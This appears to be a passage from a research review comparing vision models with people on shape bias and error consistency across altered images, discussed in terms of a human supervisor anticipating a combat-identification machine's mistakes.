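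In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) object that shape bias measures shape only relative to texture, although a good observer could use both. They generated pairs of pictures in which both pictures consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit only if it labels both correctly, so it has to use the arrangement. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about 1% of the time.

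The best of the 86 models approached human performance. A version of SigLIP scored 78%, against 24% for a conventionally trained vision transformer of the same size, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. Some large pretrained models can therefore recognise objects from the overall arrangement of their parts. Training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias but made little or no difference to the anagram score. This suggests that the networks in the 2018 study learned to rely less on texture without getting much better at recognising how an object's parts are arranged. Across all the models, the correlation between shape bias and anagram score was 0.64.

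### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question whether cue-conflict images, which set shape against texture, show what a network relies on in ordinary images. A network may follow whichever cue is more prominent, and the texture in these images often covers the background as well as the object. The texture can also include contours and colours from its source image. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

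They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy dropped. They smoothed away surface detail while keeping strong edges, removed colour, or cut the image into squares and shuffled them. Shuffling nine large squares disrupts the overall shape, and shuffling 36 small ones also breaks up local contours. Twenty people and a range of networks labelled the altered images. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each kept.

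| Observer | Texture smoothed | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |

Small-scale shape mattered most to every observer in the table, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no built-in texture bias. The basic ResNet-50 still differed from people, losing a fifth of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed, while people lost 2%. CLIP's results were the closest to people's overall.

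The method also has weaknesses. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling adds artificial edges that could cause a network to make errors unrelated to shape. A ResNet-50 had labelled most of the images with high confidence, so the test included few difficult cases.

Some of the researchers who created the original test accept the objection about accuracy but still use the measure. Robert Geirhos co-wrote the 2024 study of vision-language models, which reports accuracy alongside shape bias because a model could get a perfect shape-bias score by mislabelling every image it would otherwise have classified by texture. Wolff and colleagues, who include two more of the original researchers, also say the score is easy to inflate, and they use it alongside error consistency and accuracy.

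That does not answer Burgert and colleagues, but the original study partly does. It also tested silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture to compete with the shape, and networks did much worse than people on both. The networks may have failed only because these pictures look so unlike ImageNet photographs, which is why the study turned to style transfer. The control experiment in which people tried to ignore shape also suggests that the icons were not the whole explanation, though textures that people could not recognise might have produced the same result.

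### Shape bias does not predict shared errors

A model that relies on shape need not make the same mistakes as a person who does. Wolff and colleagues report both measures for the two large models:

| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.87 | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 78% |

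ViT-22B is much closer than OpenCLIP to people in shape bias but slightly further from them in error consistency. The 0.02 difference in error consistency is too small, given how uncertain the rankings are, to show that OpenCLIP's errors are more human-like. But ViT-22B's much higher shape bias did not bring a visible gain in consistency. Similarly, the ViT-22B version with a shape bias of 0.87 did not have the highest error consistency in its family.

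Shape bias measures whether a model's answers follow shape or texture in a single set of images, whereas error consistency also draws on noisy and low-contrast images, in which shape and texture do not conflict. Two observers could both recognise vehicles by outline and still misidentify different ones, for instance if one struggled with haze and the other with unusual angles. The two measures can also rise together, as they do when researchers blur OpenCLIP's test images.

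Silhouettes test shape recognition more directly because they contain no texture. Athreya and Malladi found that 34 of their 45 models identified silhouettes more accurately than people did, but 30 of those 34 fell short of the human–human ceiling for error consistency. SigLIP, for example, was more accurate than people but shared little of their pattern of errors. CLIP was about as accurate as people and nearly reached the ceiling.

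### A repainted or camouflaged vehicle

Knowing that a machine prefers shape would help a supervisor most when a vehicle has unfamiliar paint. The paint leaves the outline intact, so a person would probably still recognise a truck and expect the machine to do so too. That expectation is safer if the machine relies on shape. A machine that relies on texture might mislabel a repainted truck in plain view, like Machine B in the earlier example, and the supervisor would have no reason to check its label.

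The shape-bias score is only indirect evidence of how a model would handle a repainted vehicle. Cue-conflict images give an object the texture of another object on the list of possible answers, but new paint may not resemble anything on the list. The smoothing test is somewhat more relevant because it removes familiar surface detail, but it used photographs of everyday objects. Results may differ for images taken from above. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on such images relied on texture much more than networks trained on ordinary photographs. They suggest this is because surface patterns define categories such as fields and residential areas, so it is unclear whether the result extends to vehicles. A more useful test would be to photograph the same vehicles in several paint schemes and count how often the model's label changes.

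Camouflage such as netting or branches can hide or break up a vehicle's outline. A person and a shape-based machine would then both lose the cue they depend on, and might well miss the same vehicle. A machine that used fine surface detail could be more useful to the person than a shape-based one in that case, even though its other errors would be harder to predict.

A model that recognised objects by shape alone could also miss a painted marking, which may be the only difference between one army's trucks and another's.

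## Has training at scale made models' mistakes more like people's?

Training on larger datasets has made vision models far more accurate on altered images. It has brought their mistakes closer to people's on some kinds of image but made little visible difference on others. Most of the evidence comes from five studies published between 2020 and 2026. They used different images and viewing times and averaged κ in different ways, so their κ values can't be compared directly.

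### Networks trained on ImageNet

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On cue-conflict images, where only the shape counted as correct, the average error consistency (κ) was 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, and 0.080 between a person and AlexNet, a network from 2012. Years of progress on ImageNet had therefore not made the networks' errors more human-like on these images. Line drawings gave the same result, but on silhouettes, networks that did better on ImageNet also agreed more with people about which images were hard.

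Low accuracy partly explains these results. On cue-conflict images, it capped ResNet-50's κ with an average person at about 0.12, and the network scored more than half of that. When a network fails on four images out of five, its errors give little information about which images are harder for it. The 2020 figures are therefore a poor baseline for later models, whose κ could rise simply because they made fewer errors.

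The networks agreed closely with each other. In all three experiments with altered images, the average κ between two networks was higher than between two people. The closest pair, at 0.793, was DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have 121 and 18 layers and different patterns of connections. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with four other networks and found the following κ values, where stylised images are photographs repainted in the style of a painting.

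| Network compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylised images | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, another convolutional design | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| A small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9, which uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

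On every kind of image, ResNet-50's errors were more consistent with those of a different architecture trained on the same photographs than with those of a ResNet-50 trained on repainted ones, although the difference was small for silhouettes. If Qian and colleagues are right about the effect of averaging label scores, the error consistency values between networks may be too high, but that would not obviously explain this pattern.

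Geirhos and colleagues point out that combining networks helps most when their errors are independent. If an armed force uses a second machine to check the first, both could misidentify the same vehicles if they had learned from the same collection of photographs, even if they came from different manufacturers.

### Accuracy caught up first

Geirhos and colleagues (2021) tested whether newer kinds of model had closed the gap. They collected 85,120 trials from 90 people on 17 kinds of altered image and compared the results with those of 52 models, which had been trained on between about one million and 940 million images.

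Averaged over all 17 kinds of image, a large vision transformer trained on 14 million images had overtaken people in accuracy, and so had Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million. CLIP was just below the human average. People saw each image for only 200 ms, as in the earlier experiments.

Error consistency produced a different ranking. Of all 52 models, CLIP had the highest κ with people, though it was still well below the κ between people. Noisy Student was the most accurate model but had the eighth-lowest κ. CLIP was trained on 400 million images, not many more than Noisy Student, so dataset size cannot fully explain the difference.

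The results also depended heavily on the kind of image. People were more accurate than most models on five kinds: sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images. On these images, a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly. On sketches, some of the models trained on the largest collections were the first to agree more with people than with standard networks.

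On the other twelve kinds of image, which included low contrast, rotation, noise and changes of colour, models had generally become more accurate than people. More accurate models were no more consistent with people on these images than less accurate ones, and a large gap remained.

Part of this split could arise because unequal accuracy limits how high κ can go. When a model is well below people's accuracy, each gain narrows the gap and leaves more room for κ to rise. Once the model has passed people, further gains widen the gap again. Some of the apparent success on the first five kinds of image, and some of the apparent failure on the other twelve, may therefore come from how many errors the models made rather than which images they got wrong.

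The conditions that matter most in combat identification also fall on both sides of the split. Better models made more human-like errors under blur, as at long range, but not under low contrast, as in haze or dusk. A supervisor who had learned to anticipate a machine's mistakes on distant vehicles might be less able to anticipate them in fog.

### Distortions that the web does not contain

Training images taken from the web probably include many of the distortions used in older tests. Geirhos and colleagues thought it likely that CLIP's training data contained more greyscale and low-contrast images than the other models' data did. High accuracy on such images might then come from familiarity, which would make it weaker evidence of how the model handles new kinds of images.

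*LAION-C* addresses this problem with six artificial distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of small photographs, another shifts strips of it sideways and separates its colours, like a digital glitch, and a third redraws it in short vertical lines. A fourth covers it with geometric shapes, a fifth covers it with patches from other photographs ("stickers"), and the sixth lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid. Each distortion comes in five strengths. Nineteen students labelled 11,400 of the images in total and saw each for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as participants in the 2021 study did.

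The table shows the percentage that models and people labelled correctly, averaged over the five strengths. The best model and the best participant differ from row to row.

| Distortion | Best model | Best participant | Average participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 54% | 58% | 51% |
| Glitch | 78% | 79% | 71% |
| Vertical lines | 58% | 55% | 44% |
| Light and dark squares | 99% | 63% | 53% |
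| Geometric shapes | 81% | 40% | 34% |
| Stickers | 53% | 36% | 29% |

EVA, a large vision transformer, was the best model, scoring 67.5% across all six distortions. The best participants averaged 55.2%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. Large-scale training is associated with much better recognition, even of distortions the models had probably never seen.

The models seem to have achieved some of this accuracy in ways that people do not. At the greatest strength, the stickers hid about 92% of the object, and *LAION-C* suggests that models that still chose the right label relied on the remaining background. A machine that identified hidden vehicles from their surroundings might be right more often than its supervisor. But the supervisor could not check its answer by looking at the vehicle, and the machine might fail when a vehicle appeared in an unusual place.

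The κ values in *LAION-C* do not show whether these models' errors are human-like. A figure caption gives the range between models and people as 0.15 to 0.45, while the main text gives 0 to 0.4. Both are close to the range in the 2021 study, and *LAION-C* concludes from this that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. However, only one person saw each image, so the study could not measure how consistent people's errors are with each other. A κ of 0.45 could be far below that level of consistency or quite close to it.

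The two studies are also hard to compare because they describe different ways of calculating κ. The 2021 scores are averages of separate κ values for each strength of distortion, whereas *LAION-C* describes comparing each model with a single list of all the human responses. If that list mixes mild and severe distortions, κ will be higher because severe distortions are hard for both people and models. Suppose a person and a model each label 90% of mildly distorted images and 30% of severely distorted ones correctly, and their errors are independent within each group. κ is then 0 within each group, but about 0.38 when equal numbers of mild and severe images are combined.

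A κ of that kind would still have some practical use, because a supervisor could expect the machine to do badly on badly degraded pictures. But it would not help the supervisor tell which of those pictures the machine had got wrong.

Unequal accuracy, by contrast, limits how high κ can be. On the images with light and dark squares, the best model was right 99% of the time and the average person 53%. Even if all the model's errors were on images that people also got wrong, κ for that distortion could not exceed about 0.03.

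### Sorting images by how hard people find them

Xu and colleagues avoid mixing easy and hard images by grouping them according to human accuracy. They took 14 of the 17 kinds of image from the 2021 study and gave each strength of distortion a score:

score = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

The logit of an accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches out differences near 100%. On undistorted images, the mean logit was 2.14 (an accuracy of about 89%) and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that reduced people's accuracy to 73%, a logit of about 1, would score (1 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4. On this scale, a certain amount of blur was about as hard as a filter that keeps only fine detail, although the resulting images look very different.

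A clustering method then sorted the distortions into four groups: negligible, mild, severe and so extreme that people were guessing. Xu and colleagues left out the last group and ranked 31 models on the mild and severe ones. They averaged each model's κ and misclassification agreement with people, then divided by the corresponding value for pairs of people viewing the same kind of image.

On mild distortions, the errors of vision-language models and convolutional networks were more human-like than those of vision transformers, even though the transformers were usually more accurate on undistorted images. On severe distortions, the errors of vision-language models and transformers were about equally human-like, and more so than those of convolutional networks. The paper's introduction gives the opposite order for convolutional networks and transformers, but its results section and abstract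 support the order given here.

Vision-language models were therefore the most consistently human-like family, but no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. Several models came close on misclassification agreement under mild distortion. This kind of agreement would be the more dangerous one in combat identification, because the machine's wrong label would seem to confirm the supervisor's own mistake.

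The comparison does not isolate the effect of scale, because the vision-language models were trained on text as well as on far more images than the convolutional networks. Most of the vision transformers were trained only on ImageNet, yet they matched the vision-language models on severe distortions. Large-scale training therefore does not seem necessary for relatively human-like errors on severely distorted images.

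### Four models reach the human level on silhouettes

The silhouette test by Athreya and Malladi covers much newer models. The 45 models were 15 image encoders, seven openly available vision-language models and 23 closed commercial models, including several generations of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The 80 silhouettes and the answers from ten people came from the 2018 study by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues.

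Four models beat people's accuracy of 71.9% and also reached the human–human ceiling of κ = 0.489. All four were closed: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4-Pro (0.493). The other 30 models more accurate than people had a median κ equal to 78% of the human value. Even the highest score does not clearly exceed the human average, because its confidence interval includes that average.

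Newer versions did not reliably make mistakes more like people's. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had κ values of 0.329 and 0.389, and Claude Sonnet 5 had 0.319, although all three were more accurate than Opus 4.6. CLIP, which is years older than any of them, scored 0.453, higher than 13 of the 23 closed models. Across all 45 models, accuracy and κ were weakly related (rank correlation 0.38).

A person who has learned where one version of a model tends to fail may therefore have to learn again after an update. If an armed force replaced a model with a more accurate one from the same company, the overall error rate could fall, but the remaining errors could occur on images where the supervisor did not expect them.

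The silhouette results come from a small test. If Claude Opus 4.6 had missed one more silhouette that all ten people missed, its κ would have risen by about 0.04. GPT-5.4-Pro exceeded the human average by only 0.004, and the researchers excluded six of its 80 answers because they could not extract a valid label from them. Both the silhouettes and the human answers had been public for years, so the commercial models' training data may have included them.

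Silhouettes are also among the images on which models were already most likely to resemble people. In 2020 they were the only kind of altered image on which better networks made more human-like errors, and in 2021 they were among the five promising kinds. A model that reaches the human level on silhouettes may not reach it on a photograph of a vehicle in a wood, where it could also use texture, colour and background.

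### Other tasks and newer models

Athreya and Malladi also gave the models three other tasks: picking the odd one out of three coloured marks, doing the same with three objects, and counting the colours in a scatterplot. The models' rankings changed considerably from task to task, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. Claude Opus 4.6, the most human-like model on silhouettes, chose the same odd object as people 40% of the time, compared with the 39% it would have scored by always choosing the same position. Its human-like errors on silhouettes therefore didn't indicate that it grouped objects as people do.

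*GestaltBench* (2026), a harder test of shape perception, also gives reason for caution. It examines whether vision-language models can combine local cues into a recognisable whole. On average, people recognised 67% of a sample of 60 items, while none of three models given the same items and questions exceeded 30%. On one family of items the best model scored 88% and people 71%, but on another the best model scored 18% and people 89%. Someone who had seen a model do well on the first family would have little reason to expect it to do so badly on the second.

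Studies of scene descriptions suggest that models can make fewer mistakes while still relying on different parts of an image than people do. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) sorted the errors of a decade of vision-language models by type and found that recent models missed, misidentified and invented objects less often than earlier ones. The only type of error that remained significant occurred when a model used different parts of the image than people did.

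Kang and colleagues tested 20 models, including the more recent GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, on questions about pictures. Thirteen beat people who glimpsed each picture for 80 ms and saw the question afterwards, but only six, including the two newest, beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked.

The kind of model also affected which people it resembled. Models such as CLIP, which process the image and text separately, made errors that overlapped most with those of people who had only glimpsed the picture, but their accuracy alone would produce about the same overlap. Models that process the image and question together and generate an answer tended to overlap most with people who had taken their time, and accuracy did not explain this. The pattern was clearest in the more accurate of these models. Resemblance to people who took their time is more relevant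 to a supervisor who can study the screen.

The stronger models of this second kind failed together on easy pictures less often than the agreement between the 2020 networks might suggest. Kang and colleagues identified 518 questions that people answered correctly when they had time, and nine or more of the eleven strongest models all missed the same question in only two cases. A second model might therefore catch many of the first model's mistakes on pictures people find easy. Most of these questions had two possible answers, though, and identifying a vehicle usually involves more.

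### Separating accuracy from error patterns

Athreya and Malladi publish each model's accuracy on the silhouettes as well as its κ, so one can separate the effect of accuracy on κ from the pattern of errors. With the human accuracy, these figures are enough to calculate what share of a model's errors an average participant also made. If the errors were independent, that share would be 28%, the proportion of silhouettes that people got wrong.

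| Observer | Accuracy | κ with people | Share of its errors that an average participant also made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 72% | 0.489 | 63% |
| ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer | 76% | 0.218 | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.510 | 69% |
| CLIP | 75% | 0.453 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.589 | 78% |
| SigLIP | 84% | 0.365 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 0.319 | 61% |

Claude Sonnet 5 had a much lower κ with people than people had with each other, but people shared its errors almost as often as they shared each other's. When one person got an image wrong, another person also missed it about 63% of the time, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 missed it only about 38% of the time, which accounts for most of the difference in κ. SigLIP similarly had a lower κ than CLIP but shared a slightly higher percentage of its errors with people. Each model made between 13 and 20 errors, so a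 single silhouette could change these percentages by five to eight points.

ViT-B/16 and GPT-5.5 make a cleaner comparison because each labelled 61 of the 80 silhouettes correctly. The average participant shared 46% of ViT-B/16's errors and 69% of GPT-5.5's. Accuracy can't explain that difference, so some recent models do make more human-like errors, at least on silhouettes. But this comparison can't show that scale is the cause, because GPT-5.5 also differs from ViT-B/16 in design and training method, and OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size.

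The last column is more informative than κ for a supervisor trying to foresee a machine's mistakes. But it cannot show whether a viewer would have realised a silhouette was hard to identify, because people can be wrong without feeling unsure.

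## What makes a model's mistakes more human-like?

Larger training collections have not reliably made models' mistakes more like people's, so researchers have looked for other causes. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos argued in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023) that programs built to generate pictures make more human-like mistakes than programs built to label them. Their main example, Google's image generator Imagen, reached an error consistency (κ) of 0.31 with people, the highest reported at the time, and a shape bias of 0.99.

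### Labelling a picture with an image generator

Imagen was trained to remove random noise from pictures using a text description, and it generates new pictures from pure noise. To classify an existing picture, Jaini and colleagues added noise to it and had Imagen remove the noise once for each of the 16 categories, using a description such as "A bad photo of a dog". They repeated this at many noise levels and chose the category whose reconstructions were closest to the original, pixel by pixel. In effect, this picks the category whose description would make Imagen most likely to produce the image. The method is too slow for practical use because every label requires at least 16 reconstructions.

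The result interested vision scientists because of a theory, dating back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, that the brain recognises things by working out what could have caused the light reaching the eye. If generating images led to human-like errors, that would be some evidence for the theory.

The first four rows of the table come from Jaini and colleagues, and the rest come from Wolff and colleagues. Both studies used the same 17 kinds of altered image.

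| Observer | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator | 0.26 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Parti, an image generator | 0.23 | 0.92 | 58% |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 0.57 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, image blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |

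Only one of the three generators, Imagen, had a higher κ than CLIP. The two models were equally accurate, so accuracy does not explain the gap of 0.03, but that gap is small for a benchmark on which models with similar scores are hard to rank.

The evidence for generators looked stronger on cue-conflict images, where all three made more human-like errors than most other models. But only the shape answer counts as correct on these images, which helps any model that follows shape, whatever the cause. Gavrikov and colleagues found that vision-language models, which generate text rather than pictures, also made more human-like errors on these images than models trained on ImageNet.

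### Blurring the image

The three generators also received images of different sizes. Stable Diffusion worked with 512 by 512 pixels and Parti with 256 by 256, but Jaini and colleagues had to shrink each image to 64 by 64 for Imagen. They listed the difference as a limitation, and Wolff and colleagues suspected it was the explanation, because shrinking an image removes fine detail, including much of its texture.

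The researchers tested OpenCLIP, which does not generate images, and altered only the pictures they gave it. Shrinking each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarging it again raised κ from 0.28 to 0.35, above Imagen's score. A Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, raised κ slightly more, to a peak of 0.37 at a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. Stronger blur raised shape bias further but lowered κ.

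Nearly all the other models tested also became more consistent with people when the images were blurred, and OpenCLIP improved across the different kinds of distortion. Removing coarse structure instead of fine detail made κ low. A model therefore does not need to generate images to reach an error consistency as high as Imagen's. Imagen's training may still have contributed to its consistency, because the experiment shows how shrinking the images affects other models, not how Imagen would perform with sharper images.

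Part of the gain in κ comes from the loss of accuracy. Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, exactly the human average, and κ can be higher when two observers are equally accurate. As a rough calculation, if the averages in the table described a single set of 100 images, the unblurred model would make 22 errors, and a typical person would share about 11 of them. The blurred model would make 28 errors, and the person would share about 15. The proportion of the model's errors that a person also made would rise only from 52% to 55%. The real figures could differ because the averages cover many distortions of unequal difficulty, but blurring may have made the model's mistakes only slightly easier for a supervisor to foresee, while adding six more errors per 100 images.

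### The match with human eyesight

Wolff and colleagues explain the effect by contrast sensitivity, or how faint a pattern of stripes can be before a person stops seeing it. With plenty of time, people see stripes of medium width best, around three pairs of light and dark stripes per degree of the visual field. During a brief flash, they see wider stripes best, so they lose fine detail first.

Wolff and colleagues adapted a standard formula for contrast sensitivity to the benchmark's 200 ms exposure and found the blur that best matched it. That blur had a standard deviation of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that had produced the highest κ. When they filtered the images with the contrast sensitivity curve itself, κ was 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the κ with that blur. On this account, a model given unblurred images has an unfair advantage over the participants because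 it receives detail that their eyes and early visual processing removed.

The account also assumes that the models' contrast sensitivity resembles that of a person with unlimited viewing time, as some earlier studies had suggested. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*. They gave 45 image encoders pairs of pictures, one plain and one with a faint striped patch, and measured how much each encoder's output changed. No encoder followed the human contrast sensitivity curve, and OpenCLIP responded very inconsistently to stripes of different widths. Blurring still makes OpenCLIP's errors more like people's, but the reason may not be simply that its contrast sensitivity matches theirs.

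### Better than people, so different from people

Earlier examples showed that κ is limited when two observers differ in accuracy. Wolff and colleagues worked out what this means for the whole benchmark. If p is the model's accuracy, q is a person's, and r is the share of images that both get right, κ can be written as:

κ = 2(r − pq) / (p + q − 2pq)

κ falls towards zero as a model nears perfect accuracy because p approaches 1 and r approaches q, which brings the numerator towards zero.

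To find the highest possible κ, they kept the human answers fixed and worked out which images an ideal model should get right. For a given number of correct answers, these are the images that most people got right, with some adjustment for differences in people's accuracy. They tried every possible number of correct answers for each distortion at each strength, then averaged the results. This gave the maximum of 0.674 mentioned earlier, at an accuracy of 67%. The maximum is below 1 because people disagree with each other, so no set of answers can match them all. It is above the human average of 0.43 because the ideal model follows the majority and avoids the lapses that make one person differ from another.

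Above 67% accuracy, the highest possible κ falls as accuracy rises. Wolff and colleagues call this curve a frontier because a model on it can become more accurate only by becoming less consistent with people. No current model is close to it. Blurred OpenCLIP, with a κ of 0.37, could in principle become much more consistent without losing accuracy.

A machine that is more accurate than people therefore cannot make exactly the same mistakes, because it classifies some images correctly that they get wrong. But its few errors could still all be mistakes that people also make, as in the earlier example of the 95% accurate machine. A supervisor might then find its errors easy to anticipate despite its low κ.

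Wolff and colleagues also expect more accurate machines to diverge from people in a deeper way, because they think a machine can surpass people only by using features that people do not use. That may often be true, but it does not follow from the frontier. A machine could use the same features as people and do better because it has no lapses in concentration and is not limited to a 200 ms glimpse.

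### Hurried and unhurried viewers

Someone supervising a combat identification system may have several seconds to look at a picture. The blur that made OpenCLIP more consistent with people who had 200 ms might not work for a supervisor, who would see more detail. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing times, partly because people would then make few errors, and many of those would be random slips. With more time, people also move their eyes around the picture, which brings in more deliberate reasoning.

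Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) varied the viewing time in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They used 3D models of 51 objects, including a cannon and an airliner, to make images of each object upright and at unusual angles, without a background. Twelve people saw each image for 40 ms and another twelve for 150 ms. Flickering noise followed each image, and then people chose between two labels. Afterwards, everyone repeated the task with no time limit and took two seconds per image on average.

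| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms | 90% | 70% |
| People, 150 ms | 98% | 88% |
| People, no time limit | 98% | 99% |
| Average of five networks | 100% | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 98% |

The five networks, which included convolutional networks and vision transformers, were about as accurate on unusual poses as people who had only 40 ms to look. But the networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with the people's, so similar accuracy does not show that a network sees roughly what a person sees at a glance. All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, apparently because of its thin legs, while most people recognised its overall structure. People tended to mistake a jellyfish for a lampshade, which has a similar shape, while the networks identified it correctly, perhaps from the pattern on its surface.

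Two features of the experiment would have widened this difference. Ollikka and colleagues used another network, EfficientNet, to choose the images, and included 45 poses because it had got them wrong. The five networks were right on only 54% of those, compared with 80% of the poses that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, while people did about equally well on both. Guessing also makes errors less consistent. If people at 40 ms either knew the answer or picked a label at random, 70% accuracy would mean they guessed on about 60% of the images, and no model could match errors that came from guesses.

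The study cannot show whether the networks' errors resembled those of unhurried people, because unhurried people made almost none. A supervisor with two seconds to look would have recognised nearly all the objects that the networks got wrong. These networks therefore resemble Machine B in the first example, whose mistakes were easy to correct but hard to anticipate. The finding could matter for identifying a vehicle that is lying on its side after an explosion, or one filmed by a drone from directly above.

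Gemini 1.5 Flash was almost as accurate as unhurried people. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that it may have benefited from considering both labels while it processed the image, as people could, or from having seen the objects in training, since the 3D models were available online. Other vision-language models of the time did much worse. GPT-4o scored 85% and Claude 3 Opus 46%. All of these models are now out of date, and the more recent tests with questions about pictures are a better guide to current systems. In those tests, models that generate answers tended to err more like people who had taken their time.

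### Training on human vision and human judgments

Blurring images when the model is used discards information, so several groups have tried to build human-like vision into the model during training. Most of them judge success by something other than error consistency, and a model can improve on those measures without its error consistency improving. When Jaini and colleagues trained and tested a ResNet-50 on images with added noise, its shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.78, but its error consistency with people (κ) fell from 0.21 to 0.18. Its accuracy also fell from 56% to 43%, which could explain some of the drop in κ. When they added noise only during training, shape bias reached 0.57 and κ rose to 0.24.

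Training a network on blurred images has raised κ less than blurring the images when the network is used. According to Wolff and colleagues, networks that Hojin Jang and Frank Tong trained on blurred images in 2024 were slightly more consistent with people than standard networks, but their κ stayed well below 0.2. This may be because a network trained on blurred images learns to cope with blur, so it no longer fails where a person with limited sight would.

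Lu and colleagues trained networks on images that became clearer over time, as a child's sight does. Blur alone raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.41, while simulating a child's poor contrast sensitivity, by removing the weakest patterns from each image early in training, raised it to 0.73. Combining blur, contrast and colour raised it to 0.85. The trained network was about twice as accurate as a conventional one on images with heavy noise, blur or bad weather, and its accuracy declined with increasing blur much as people's did. However, Lu and colleagues did not report error consistency, and two observers whose accuracy falls at the same rate may still fail on different images. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) applies a similar method to video and also reports gains in robustness.

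Another approach is to teach a model which things people consider similar. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) started with 4.7 million judgments in which people had picked the odd one out of three objects. They adjusted a version of SigLIP to reproduce these choices, used it to label ten million new sets of three images, and trained other models on those labels. On sets drawn from broadly different categories, the trained models chose the same image as most people 66% to 69% of the time, compared with 36% to 57% before this training.

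The models' uncertainty also became more human-like. On the same sets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. If this carried over to identifying vehicles, a model's uncertainty could alert its supervisor to the pictures that people find difficult, but the experiment tested only similarity judgments.

The main results do not include error consistency, which can't be calculated from odd-one-out choices because they have no correct answer. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that models tend to mislabel and people find easier, provides some indirect evidence. It rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, so the trained models made fewer of the errors that people would find surprising.

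Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, adjusted the part of a vision transformer that determines how much weight it gives to each region of an image, so that these weights better matched records of where people look. The model then gave more weight to small objects than to large ones, as people do, and more weight to people and animals than before. But human gaze is concentrated on fewer regions than the model's attention was, and the training closed only about a tenth of that gap. A similar procedure failed on a ResNet-50, whose accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80% to 69%.

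The transformer's accuracy stayed the same, including on distorted images. Knights did not report error consistency, so we don't know whether the model still got the same images wrong. A model that looks at the same part of a picture as a person may still give a different answer, just as two people can look at the same distant truck and disagree about what it is.

Wolff and colleagues came closest to training for error consistency directly. They kept OpenCLIP fixed and had a program learn which levels of detail to remove from the images to make the model's errors as human-like as possible. The program learned another form of blur, which gave a κ of 0.38. This may be slightly too high, because they fitted and tested the filter on the same images. On images that the ideal model should get wrong, the program rewarded OpenCLIP for choosing the most plausible wrong label. An armed force that trained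 a machine this way would be teaching it to misidentify the vehicles that people misidentify.

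## Can people predict when a vision model will be wrong?

Without practice, people predict a vision model's correct answers well and its errors badly, largely because they expect it to see what they see. Practice with feedback has improved their predictions in some experiments but made little difference in others. People feel that a machine is more predictable when it makes mistakes on the same cases they would, but it is unclear whether they predict more of its errors.

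### Three kinds of prediction

A supervisor may want to predict which label the machine will give, whether that label will be wrong, or which conditions make errors likely. They can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, if the supervisor and the machine both mistake a truck half hidden by trees for a tank, the supervisor will correctly predict the label "tank" but won't realize that it is wrong.

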